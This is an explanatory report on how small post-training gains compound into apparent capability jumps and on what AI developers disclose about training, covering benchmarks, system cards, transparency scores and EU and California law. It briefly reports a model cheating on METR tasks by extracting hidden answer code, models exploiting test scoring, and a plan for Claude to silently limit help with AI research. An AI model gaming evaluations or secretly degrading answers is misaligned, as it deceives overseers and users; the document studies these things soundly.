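The philosopher Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of human working time, which is the simple formula with minutes in place of steps. If so, an agent's 50% horizon should be about 3.1 times as long as its 80% horizon, but METR had measured a ratio of 4 to 6. Ord withdrew the proposal in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Hamilton (2026) fitted curves in which the failure rate falls during a task. If the rate falls as it does in those fits, halving it throughout a task would make the horizon about 3.2 times as long.

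Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the same curves can arise without any such decline. Suppose every task has its own constant failure rate. Agents fail even short tasks of the difficult kinds, so the long tasks they complete are mostly easy kinds, and the average failure rate appears to fall as tasks get longer.

Repeated runs can help to distinguish these explanations. If an agent completes a task with probability $e^{-H}$, it succeeds in both of two independent runs with probability $e^{-2H}$, which is also its chance of succeeding in a single run if its failure rate doubled. Comparing the horizon for one success with the horizon for two therefore shows how much doubling the failure rate shortens the tasks an agent can do, and how much halving it would lengthen them.

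The factor is 2 at a constant rate, but Zhao's estimates from METR's current data imply about 1.4 for the median frontier model. At 1.4, doubling the horizon would take about ten improvements of 13% instead of five. Applying the estimates to improvements in this way is an inference from Zhao's model, which assumes that separate runs are independent and that the spread of difficulty is the same for short and long tasks. When Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people, no frontier model's factor was clearly below 2.

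Small gains therefore probably compound on real tasks, but it is unsettled whether halving errors multiplies the horizon by 1.4, 2 or 3. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* uses a model that doesn't divide tasks into steps. It treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like a chess opponent's, and fits the data about as well.

### All-or-nothing scoring

The arithmetic of long tasks also applies within a single answer. Suppose a test accepts a ten-token answer only if every token is right. As the accuracy per token rises from 60% to 70%, 80%, 90% and 95%, the test score rises from 1% to 3%, 11%, 35% and 60%. Steady improvement in the model therefore produces a score that barely changes at first and then rises steeply.

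Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo made this argument in 2023 against *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), which had described abilities that seemed to appear suddenly once models passed a certain size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reproduces their comparison, in which exact-match scores jump while the probability the models assign to the correct tokens improves smoothly.

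Scoring doesn't explain every jump, though. The 2022 paper had already used measures that give partial credit on three tasks, and the jumps remained. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked the probability that models gave to the correct option on two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Even this smooth measure began to improve only after the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), another survey, lists further tasks where the jump persists, including modular arithmetic and some kinds of translation. All of this work concerns pretraining and model size. In post-training, a strict reward can cause a real jump in what the model learns, as on the HAS puzzles. Unlike partial credit on a test, which affects only the reported scores, partial credit in training changes the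 model itself.

Many users need the whole task done. A program that carries out 49 of 50 steps of a bank transfer may be worthless, and an invoice for 12 pens is either right or wrong. For these users, the rise from 36% to 61% is real even though the errors per step fell smoothly. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) likewise treats the dispute as partly about whether a model has mastered the task. Developers can still use the smooth measure to anticipate a rise before the number of finished tasks changes much.

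Measuring ability by the time people need for a task can also create apparent jumps. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how difficult 228 of METR's tasks were for 26 AI models and compared this with the time people needed. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that took people 2 minutes and tasks that took 30. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a developer's models improved steadily, their progress would seem fast from 3 to 30 minutes and slower after that.

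### Release timing

Suppose the developer in the first table makes one improvement a month and releases a new model after the fifth. The developer sees success on 50-step tasks rise by about five points a month, while the public sees 36% for five months and then 61%.

Anthropic had a similar jump in 2026. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 157.7 when it came out on 28 May, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 when it came out on 9 June. The best models in the index have improved by about 14 points a year, so a gain of 4.8 points in 12 days equals about four months of normal progress. Anthropic must have done most of the work on Fable 5 before it released Opus 4.8.

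One release can also change an estimate of how fast a company is improving. Between the end of February 2024 and the end of September 2025, Anthropic's best public score rose by about 13 points a year. From then until the release of Opus 4.8, it rose by about 16 points a year, 1.3 times the earlier rate. Including Fable 5, which was released twelve days later, raises the second figure to 22 points a year, 1.7 times the earlier rate.

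METR included unreleased models when it assessed Anthropic's progress in November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports METR's estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz adds that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace, but that the unreleased models don't fit this explanation. According to Globaia, METR's estimate is higher than Anthropic's own mainly because it includes newer unreleased models. METR's estimate is subjective and covers only one company.

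Release delays make the capability jumps between public models larger. Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks models, lists GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff as April 2026, about five months before OpenAI released it. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that OpenAI has since dropped its planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. If a later model includes GPT-6.1 Astra's improvements, the public will get them together with any later ones.

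### Whether frontier releases show breaks

The best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) began rising faster in 2024 but have shown no clear jump since. Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024, when growth became 90% faster, and notes that this roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. Since September 2024, reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year and other models by 6. Extending the 14-point trend from GPT-5's score in August 2025 gives 165 for September 2026. Epoch AI scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 that month. Recent models' scores have error ranges of about three points either way, so Astra is close to the trend.

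However, the index is not very sensitive to jumps. It averages many benchmarks, so a leap in one skill has little effect on it. The trend also follows the best model from any company, and companies release at different times, so a large step by one company may only bring it level with a rival.

**Cyber tasks.** The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests how well AI systems carry out cyberattacks on their own. Its May 2026 report, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, found that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 exceeded the trend of earlier models. The two models come from different companies, so a peculiarity of one training recipe is an unlikely explanation. An attack usually takes many steps and fails if one essential step fails, so modest gains per step could compound into such a rise. But the results would look much the same if the models had acquired a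 new skill.

**ARC-AGI-3.** This benchmark puts models into unfamiliar game-like environments and measures how efficiently they learn to solve them. Its developer, the ARC Prize Foundation, found that the best model available at its release in March 2026 scored 0.50%. In early September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the same standard software around the model. The foundation's president called this performance "a meaningful step change", according to Live Science.

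The rise was fairly even in odds, although it looks like a jump in percentage points. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July. The odds grew by a factor of about 3 a month between March and July, and about 2.7 between July and September. Three scores from two companies are weak evidence of a trend, and this benchmark's score isn't simply the share of tasks solved. Still, a developer who had plotted the odds would have found Astra's result much less surprising.

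The software around the model also made a large difference. With an adapter that manages context using a method OpenAI designed, Astra scored 99.9%, a gain of 37 points without further training. That gain is larger than Opus 5's entire score.

METR's time horizons should be the best evidence on long tasks, but its test suite has become too easy for the newest models. METR (2026) extended the suite to 228 tasks in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Since May, METR has warned that it can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with these tasks. If a model solves nearly all of them, its measured horizon depends on a handful of failures.

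Cheating also makes measured horizons uncertain. METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same set-up, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts. A change in how cheating is detected or scored could therefore produce or remove a jump by itself.

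On 20 November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which presents measurements from a new suite with much longer and more open-ended tasks. The post's full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The earlier figure was about four months. If these press accounts are right, the horizon has kept growing exponentially without a break, at a slightly faster rate.

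Many small improvements could sustain that pace. Under the simple formula, a developer would need one 13% cut in errors about every three weeks. With the weaker compounding that Zhao's estimates imply, it would need one every 11 days.

Results are much less impressive on work that can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. This result is also all-or-nothing, so it can't show whether the designs are getting closer to being useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines real work inside companies. The length of task that OpenAI's models completed there 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.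 The exponential trend may therefore hold mainly for self-contained tasks that code can check.

### Separating post-training from everything else

In all of these series, a higher score can come from any mix of post-training, a new base model, better tools and more compute per answer, and public evidence seldom shows how much each contributed.

Changing only the compute used per answer can have a large effect on scores. GPT-6 Astra scores from 43 to 57 points on Artificial Analysis's index, depending on the effort setting the user chooses. Developers also change the compute used per answer between versions. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many tokens as Fable 5 on the same tests, so some of its improvement may come from longer answers. Fable 5 may have had a larger base model than Anthropic's earlier public models. Artificial Analysis (2026)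 infers this from the model's high accuracy on factual questions, which tends to rise with model size. Much of the improvement from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, which came out 12 days later, may therefore come from pretraining.

DeepSeek's models offer a rare chance to hold the base model fixed, because the company built four releases on the same one within about five months. Their scores in Epoch AI's table are:

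| Model | Released | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated | March 2025 | 137.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142.0 |

R1 came out 25 days after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, which is nearly six months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Because R1 writes out long reasoning before it answers, its gain reflects both training and the compute used per answer. The March update of V3 gained 4.0 points without a separate reasoning phase. That gain is the better estimate of what post-training added, although the error ranges of the two V3 scores overlap. Neither gain affects the frontier trend, because OpenAI's o1 had already scored 142.7 before DeepSeek released any of the four.

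## What laboratories publish and withhold

How much outsiders can learn about the cause of a gain depends largely on what the developer publishes. The comparison of DeepSeek's four releases is possible because DeepSeek disclosed that they share a base model. OpenAI has not confirmed which of its models share one, so outsiders cannot make the same comparison for GPT-4o and o3.

### From open data to bare results

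Olmo 3 is close to the open extreme. The Allen Institute for AI released the data for every stage, the training and evaluation code, the training logs and the intermediate checkpoints. Someone who doubts that the DPO stage helped can take the checkpoint from before it and rerun the stage with other data. Ettinger and colleagues also released a reinforcement learning set-up that starts from the base model, with data they had checked against the base model's earlier training data. They did this because most RLVR research starts from models whose pretraining data is secret, which makes contamination hard to rule out.

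Even this record is incomplete. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that training the 32B thinking model took about 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 GPUs, which would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. The estimate covers applying their best recipe, including repeated post-training runs to tune the settings, but not the research that produced the recipe.

Amazon's account of Rufus-Air is less complete but still very detailed. It names the base model, lists every stage and describes several rewards that went wrong. Another team can follow a recipe like this, but it can't repeat the exact experiment without the same tasks, graders and checkpoints. If its result is different, any of these could be the cause.

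Technical reports from larger developers usually describe the stages of post-training and include a few selected comparisons. NVIDIA reported scores before and after each round of distillation for Nemotron 3 Ultra. DeepSeek explained how it merged V4's specialists but gave no ablation showing that its method worked better than alternatives. Developers often release the weights too, but outsiders can't tell from the final weights alone what post-training added. For example, Alibaba released Qwen 3 32B without its base model, so outsiders can't measure how the model performed before post-training. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found none with the complete data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026).

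For most of the strongest models, the main public document is a system card, which reports safety tests and benchmark results but contains very little about method.

### What the training sections leave out

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, has about 245 pages. The section on training data and process takes up roughly one of them, and much of that page is about web crawling. Post-training gets a single sentence, in which Anthropic mentions "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" to make the model an assistant with the values in its constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave. The section omits:

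- the base model's size, and whether any earlier Claude model shares it
- the amount of training compute, and how Anthropic divided it between pretraining and post-training
- the stages, their order, and the data and rewards in each
- ablations, or scores from one stage to the next
- changes that Anthropic tried and dropped

Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes monitoring the model's behaviour during reinforcement learning and studying how post-training affected its tendency to take destructive actions. These passages confirm that Anthropic used reinforcement learning, but they don't show how many points it added on any benchmark.

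Anthropic opened the training section of its card for Claude Fable 5 in nearly the same words. Because the description fits several models equally well, readers can't use it to explain why one scores higher than another.

OpenAI's system cards also give little space to training. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the section on data and training starts on page 6 and ends by page 7, and the chapter on dangerous capabilities starts on page 71. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, also has one section on data and training and dozens on evaluations and safeguards. In the corresponding section of the GPT-5 card, from August 2025, OpenAI listed broad types of data and said that it uses reinforcement learning to train its models to reason, but did not disclose the base model, the amount of compute or the training stages.

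In its November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro, Google did disclose that the model was not a modification or fine-tune of an earlier one. The gain over Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore cannot have come entirely from new post-training on the old base. Google also named the kinds of post-training data, such as instruction and preference data, but did not give the amounts or say what each kind contributed.

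Developers sometimes revise their cards. Six days after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI added details about which alignment evaluations it had built after training. These details help readers judge whether training could have prepared the model for a given test, so a citation should include the card's version.

### What developers say caused their gains

On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes the model to years of research and large-scale work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. This list covers nearly every part of making a model, and OpenAI doesn't say how much each contributed.

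For Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that its models' rate of improvement on an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen by a factor of between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which earlier model it took as the turning point. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, so the company had to judge whether AI had caused the acceleration.

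Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, without significant help from the AI models of the time. It called this its most direct evidence but also the least able to be supported in public, because the details were "research-sensitive". External reviewers received more information.

This claim, if true, rules out only one cause. Anthropic doesn't say whether the advances were in pretraining or post-training, or how much of the gain came from additional compute. The method may also favour large advances, since interviewees are more likely to remember one breakthrough than twenty changes that each added half a point. Anthropic also had an interest in the answer, because a different answer could have meant that the model had crossed the threshold.

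The supporting evidence is easier to assess. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas at scale. In the first weeks of internal use, some employees claimed that the model had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

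The acceleration is also hard to measure because few benchmarks are difficult enough to place Mythos Preview precisely. Anthropic acknowledges that another reasonable selection of benchmarks could change the model's score. The company was less confident in its conclusion about AI's role than it had been for any previous model.

### 722 manuscripts from an unnamed model

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released or named. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant enough. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

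Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that an independent panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and compute behind such results. OpenAI disclosed compute estimates but not the model's name or the prompts. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI grouped the manuscripts into 372 families of related results and released abridged summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of them.

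Mathematicians can check a proof without knowing anything about the system that wrote it. OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean version. A Lean proof shows that the argument is valid, but not that the result is new or important. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others.

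The proofs that survive checking are strong evidence that OpenAI has a very capable system, but they don't indicate what made it capable, which could have been post-training, a new base model or more compute per problem. Business Standard mentions OpenAI's statement that an internal model had solved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training, but the statement as reported doesn't specify the kind of training.

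The missing prompts also make it harder to judge how much credit the model deserves, because a prompt might just state the problem or might include a useful idea from a mathematician. The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, citing Scientific American, reports that nearly all the results came from one agent responding to one prompt.

OpenAI improved on its earlier practice by giving the number of problems it attempted. In August it had published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with solutions that it said cost under $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems had used up the same budget without being solved (Willison, 2026). The newer figures of 4,000 attempted problems and 372 families still don't give a reliable success rate, because a family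 can contain several results and OpenAI chose what to publish. The true rate could be higher or lower than the 9% obtained by dividing one figure by the other.

### Why developers keep methods secret

The most obvious reason laboratories withhold details is competition. A change equivalent to using 1.2 times the compute would help a rival about as much, and the rival could skip the failed attempts that led to it. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, it withheld details such as the model's architecture, and its technical report gave the competitive landscape and safety as the reasons.

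Some companies delay publication. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review of research papers and introduced a six-month embargo on strategically important work in generative AI. The frontier usually advances 14 ECI points a year, so it will have moved about 7 points by the time an embargoed method is published. Review also affects which findings become public, since a company has more reason to hold back a technique that works than one that doesn't.

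Developers also withhold some of their models' output. Since o1 in September 2024, OpenAI has hidden its models' raw reasoning from users and shown a summary instead, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Full reasoning traces are very useful for distillation, which trains one model on another's output. For example, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Base on DeepSeek-R1's solutions improved it far more than DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning run on the same base model.

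A competitor who sees only final answers can still fine-tune a model on them, but the model gets no examples of the reasoning behind them. On-policy distillation would also require the teacher's token probabilities, which commercial services generally don't provide. Even so, OpenAI says it strengthened its protections against unauthorised distillation for GPT-6.2, in a passage that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

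Gains are harder to interpret when developers hide a model's reasoning. If a model solves an old competition problem, its full reasoning might show whether it worked out the answer or recalled a known solution, but a summary can omit that evidence. Developers charge for reasoning tokens, so outsiders can still count them and tell when a new model uses more of them.

**Misuse and dangerous research.** Publishing how to train a better cyber agent also helps attackers, and some developers worry that sharing methods for improving AI could speed up a dangerous race. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would limit its help with some frontier AI development work without telling users when it did so. Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Willison objected that such a model would silently corrupt its answers to slow down research that conflicted with Anthropic's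 goals, and later noted that Anthropic had backed down after researchers protested. Companies that cite safety as a reason for secrecy may be sincere, but secrecy also serves their commercial interests, so outsiders can't tell how much weight they give to safety.

A detailed list of training data can become evidence in a copyright case, which gives laboratories a reason not to publish one. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. Post-training adds another legal risk, because several companies forbid customers to use their models' outputs to train competing models. A developer that had done so would have good reason to describe its data vaguely, but vague wording isn't evidence that it did. For example, the Mythos Preview card mentions synthetic data from "other models", which could mean Anthropic's own.

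Secrecy also hinders research. The dispute about why random rewards improve Qwen models would be much easier to settle if Alibaba had published the models' pretraining data. Companies probably also repeat many of each other's failed experiments, if their teams discard anything like the share of attempts that the AutoTrainess agent did. Published work can save much of this effort, as it did for ScaleRL, which combined techniques that other researchers had already described.

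### The Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores AI companies on 100 indicators of what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition, reports an average score of 40, down from 58 in 2024. Training data and training compute are among the subjects companies disclose least about.

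Individual scores vary widely among the 13 companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each (Exame, *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos*, 2026). Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) divides the companies into three groups, with the top group scoring around 75 and the middle group, which includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, around 35.

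The fall of 18 points probably overstates how much companies' behaviour changed, because the 2025 edition added new indicators and included some companies for the first time, including xAI, which scored very low. Declines at individual companies are somewhat better evidence. AlgeriaTech News' *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* reports that Meta fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18. The new indicators affect those scores too, but they would be unlikely to halve the score of a company that still published as much as before.

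Meta and DeepSeek both scored low on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, even though they release model weights. Who a company sells to seems to matter more than whether it releases weights. The four companies that sell only to businesses averaged about five times as many points as the other nine for disclosing data, compute and other inputs. Business customers may be in a better position to demand this information, but four companies are too few to be sure, and IBM alone raises their average considerably.

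A developer can earn points by disclosing its data sources and total compute without publishing any ablations, so a high score doesn't mean that a company has explained its gains.

### What the law requires

European and American rules both count post-training towards their compute thresholds, but they differ in what a developer must disclose and to whom.

| | European Union | California (SB 53) |
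|---|---|---|
| Threshold for the strictest rules | presumed systemic risk above $10^{25}$ operations | frontier model above $10^{26}$ operations |
| Does post-training compute count? | yes, and so does generating synthetic data | yes, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| When do documents need an update? | when the model changes materially | when the developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model |
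| Who sees how the developer trained the model? | the EU's AI Office, on request | no one, unless the developer volunteers it |

Suppose a developer pretrains a model with $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations and then uses another $2 \times 10^{24}$ for reinforcement learning. Post-training takes the total over the European threshold, and the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 treat any further development by the original developer after the main pretraining run, including work done after release, as part of the same model's life cycle. If OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on one base model, they would seem to count as a single model under the guidelines. OpenAI would then have to keep that model's documentation up to date instead of starting again with each release.

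An outside company that modifies a model becomes a provider with its own duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which is a high threshold. Olmo 3's 32B thinking model took about 47 days of pretraining, mostly on 1,024 GPUs, and about 9 days of post-training. In GPU time, post-training was at most about a fifth of pretraining, so another company could repeat all of it on the same base model and probably stay below the limit. The limit is based on compute rather than on how much the model improves, and post-training can produce large gains with little compute.

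Providers must keep technical documentation that covers the main steps of training and the reasons for important design choices. They must give it to the AI Office when asked. Companies that build on the model receive less detailed information, and the public gets a summary of the training data. Most providers of free and open-source models don't have to keep this documentation, unless their models pose a systemic risk.

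The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, Meta has refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires a report to the AI Office on the risks of each model above the systemic-risk threshold. If further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities, the signatory must update the report before making the changed version available. It must also update the reports for its most capable models at least every six months. These rules guard against many small changes adding up between major releases, though the public may see only a summary.

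Since January 2026, California's law has required developers to publish a report for each new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as its intended uses. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. They don't have to describe training stages, data or ablations, and they can remove trade secrets from what they publish. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but it requires large companies to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide what counts. A company can therefore largely choose how many small improvements to make before it must publish a new report.

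New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's law and uses the same compute threshold, so it is unlikely to lead to much more disclosure about post-training. It gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days.

### Gains made after a safety evaluation

Developers writing safety frameworks face the same problem of deciding when a series of small changes calls for new tests. An earlier version of Anthropic's policy required the company to repeat its full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. Google DeepMind's first framework, in 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

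Anthropic's current policy relies more on judgement. According to the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic must publish a discussion of the new risks when it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last Risk Report, a regular public assessment of its models. Comparing new models with the last report is sensible, because if Anthropic compared each model only with the one before it, ten small improvements could pass without review even if they added up to a large one. The policy still depends heavily on the word "significantly", which a company can interpret narrowly.

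The policy also allows an assessment of one model to cover another. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic notes that the model is not more capable overall than Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. Reusing an assessment saves work and is often reasonable. But a model that is less capable on average can still be better at one dangerous task, so it also has to be tested in the areas that matter for safety.

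OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, as well as incremental updates and distilled models whose capabilities increase by an unexpectedly large amount. OpenAI has to test an update at least briefly to notice such an increase. GPT-6.2 Astra, released 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, shows why even minor versions deserve attention. OpenAI determined that it was the company's first publicly released model to reach the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, according to the model's card as quoted by Mowshowitz.

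A full assessment before release can also become outdated without any new training. For example, the adapter that raised Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points left the model's weights unchanged. The EU's Code lists new tools and more compute per answer, along with post-training, as changes that can require an updated report.

### What an outsider can check

Outsiders can often confirm that a new model is better, but rarely why.

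| Question | Evidence that can answer it | Usually available for closed models? |
|---|---|---|
| Is the released model better? | independent tests with the same software and settings | yes |
| Is it better at the same cost or length? | prices and token counts | yes |
| Has it seen the questions? | tests written after its training data ends | yes, but often with few questions |
| Did post-training cause the gain? | old and new recipes on the same base model | rarely |
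| Which change caused it? | ablations, or checkpoints on which others can run them | almost never |

The model in an announcement has to be the one customers get, because buyers need results from the version on sale. The ARC Prize Foundation found that the final version of OpenAI's o3 did worse on the foundation's benchmark than the preview tested earlier, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. Scores from an unreleased model are still some evidence of what a laboratory can do.

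Settings can also affect a comparison. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims better results with fewer output tokens. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports one comparison in which Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. OpenAI ran Astra at its "xhigh" setting and Fable at its maximum, so some of the cost difference may come from the settings.

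The two scores also cover different tasks. Astra's includes all 122, while Fable's includes only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable averaged 50 on the 113 tasks, its score on the full set could be anywhere from 46.3 to 53.7, depending on its results on the other nine. The exclusion alone probably can't explain a lead of 5.5 points, but it makes the size of the lead uncertain.

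Independent testers can also check whether a high score comes from doing the task or from exploiting the scoring. The security start-up Gray Swan measured how often models exploit the scoring across 25 scenarios. UA.News' *Моделі OpenAI й Anthropic рідше обходять систему оцінювання*, which relays a TechCrunch report, gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The testers needed only access to the models. The result makes it less likely that Astra's scores come from exploiting the scoring, though it doesn't show what OpenAI did differently in training.

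Outsiders trying to identify the cause of a gain have to rely on what the developer discloses or on indirect clues, such as the model's factual knowledge and answer length. A new knowledge cutoff usually means new training data, but developers can add recent text without pretraining a model from scratch. Such clues can make a claim more or less plausible, but they can't separate the effect of better rewards from that of better data.

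Private access can fill part of this gap. Anthropic gave external reviewers details it wouldn't publish about the Mythos Preview advance, and the AI Office can ask a developer to describe how it trained its model. But to test a causal claim, a reviewer would also need at least the scores after each stage on a fixed set of tests, the main ablations, and a count of the changes the developer tried and abandoned.
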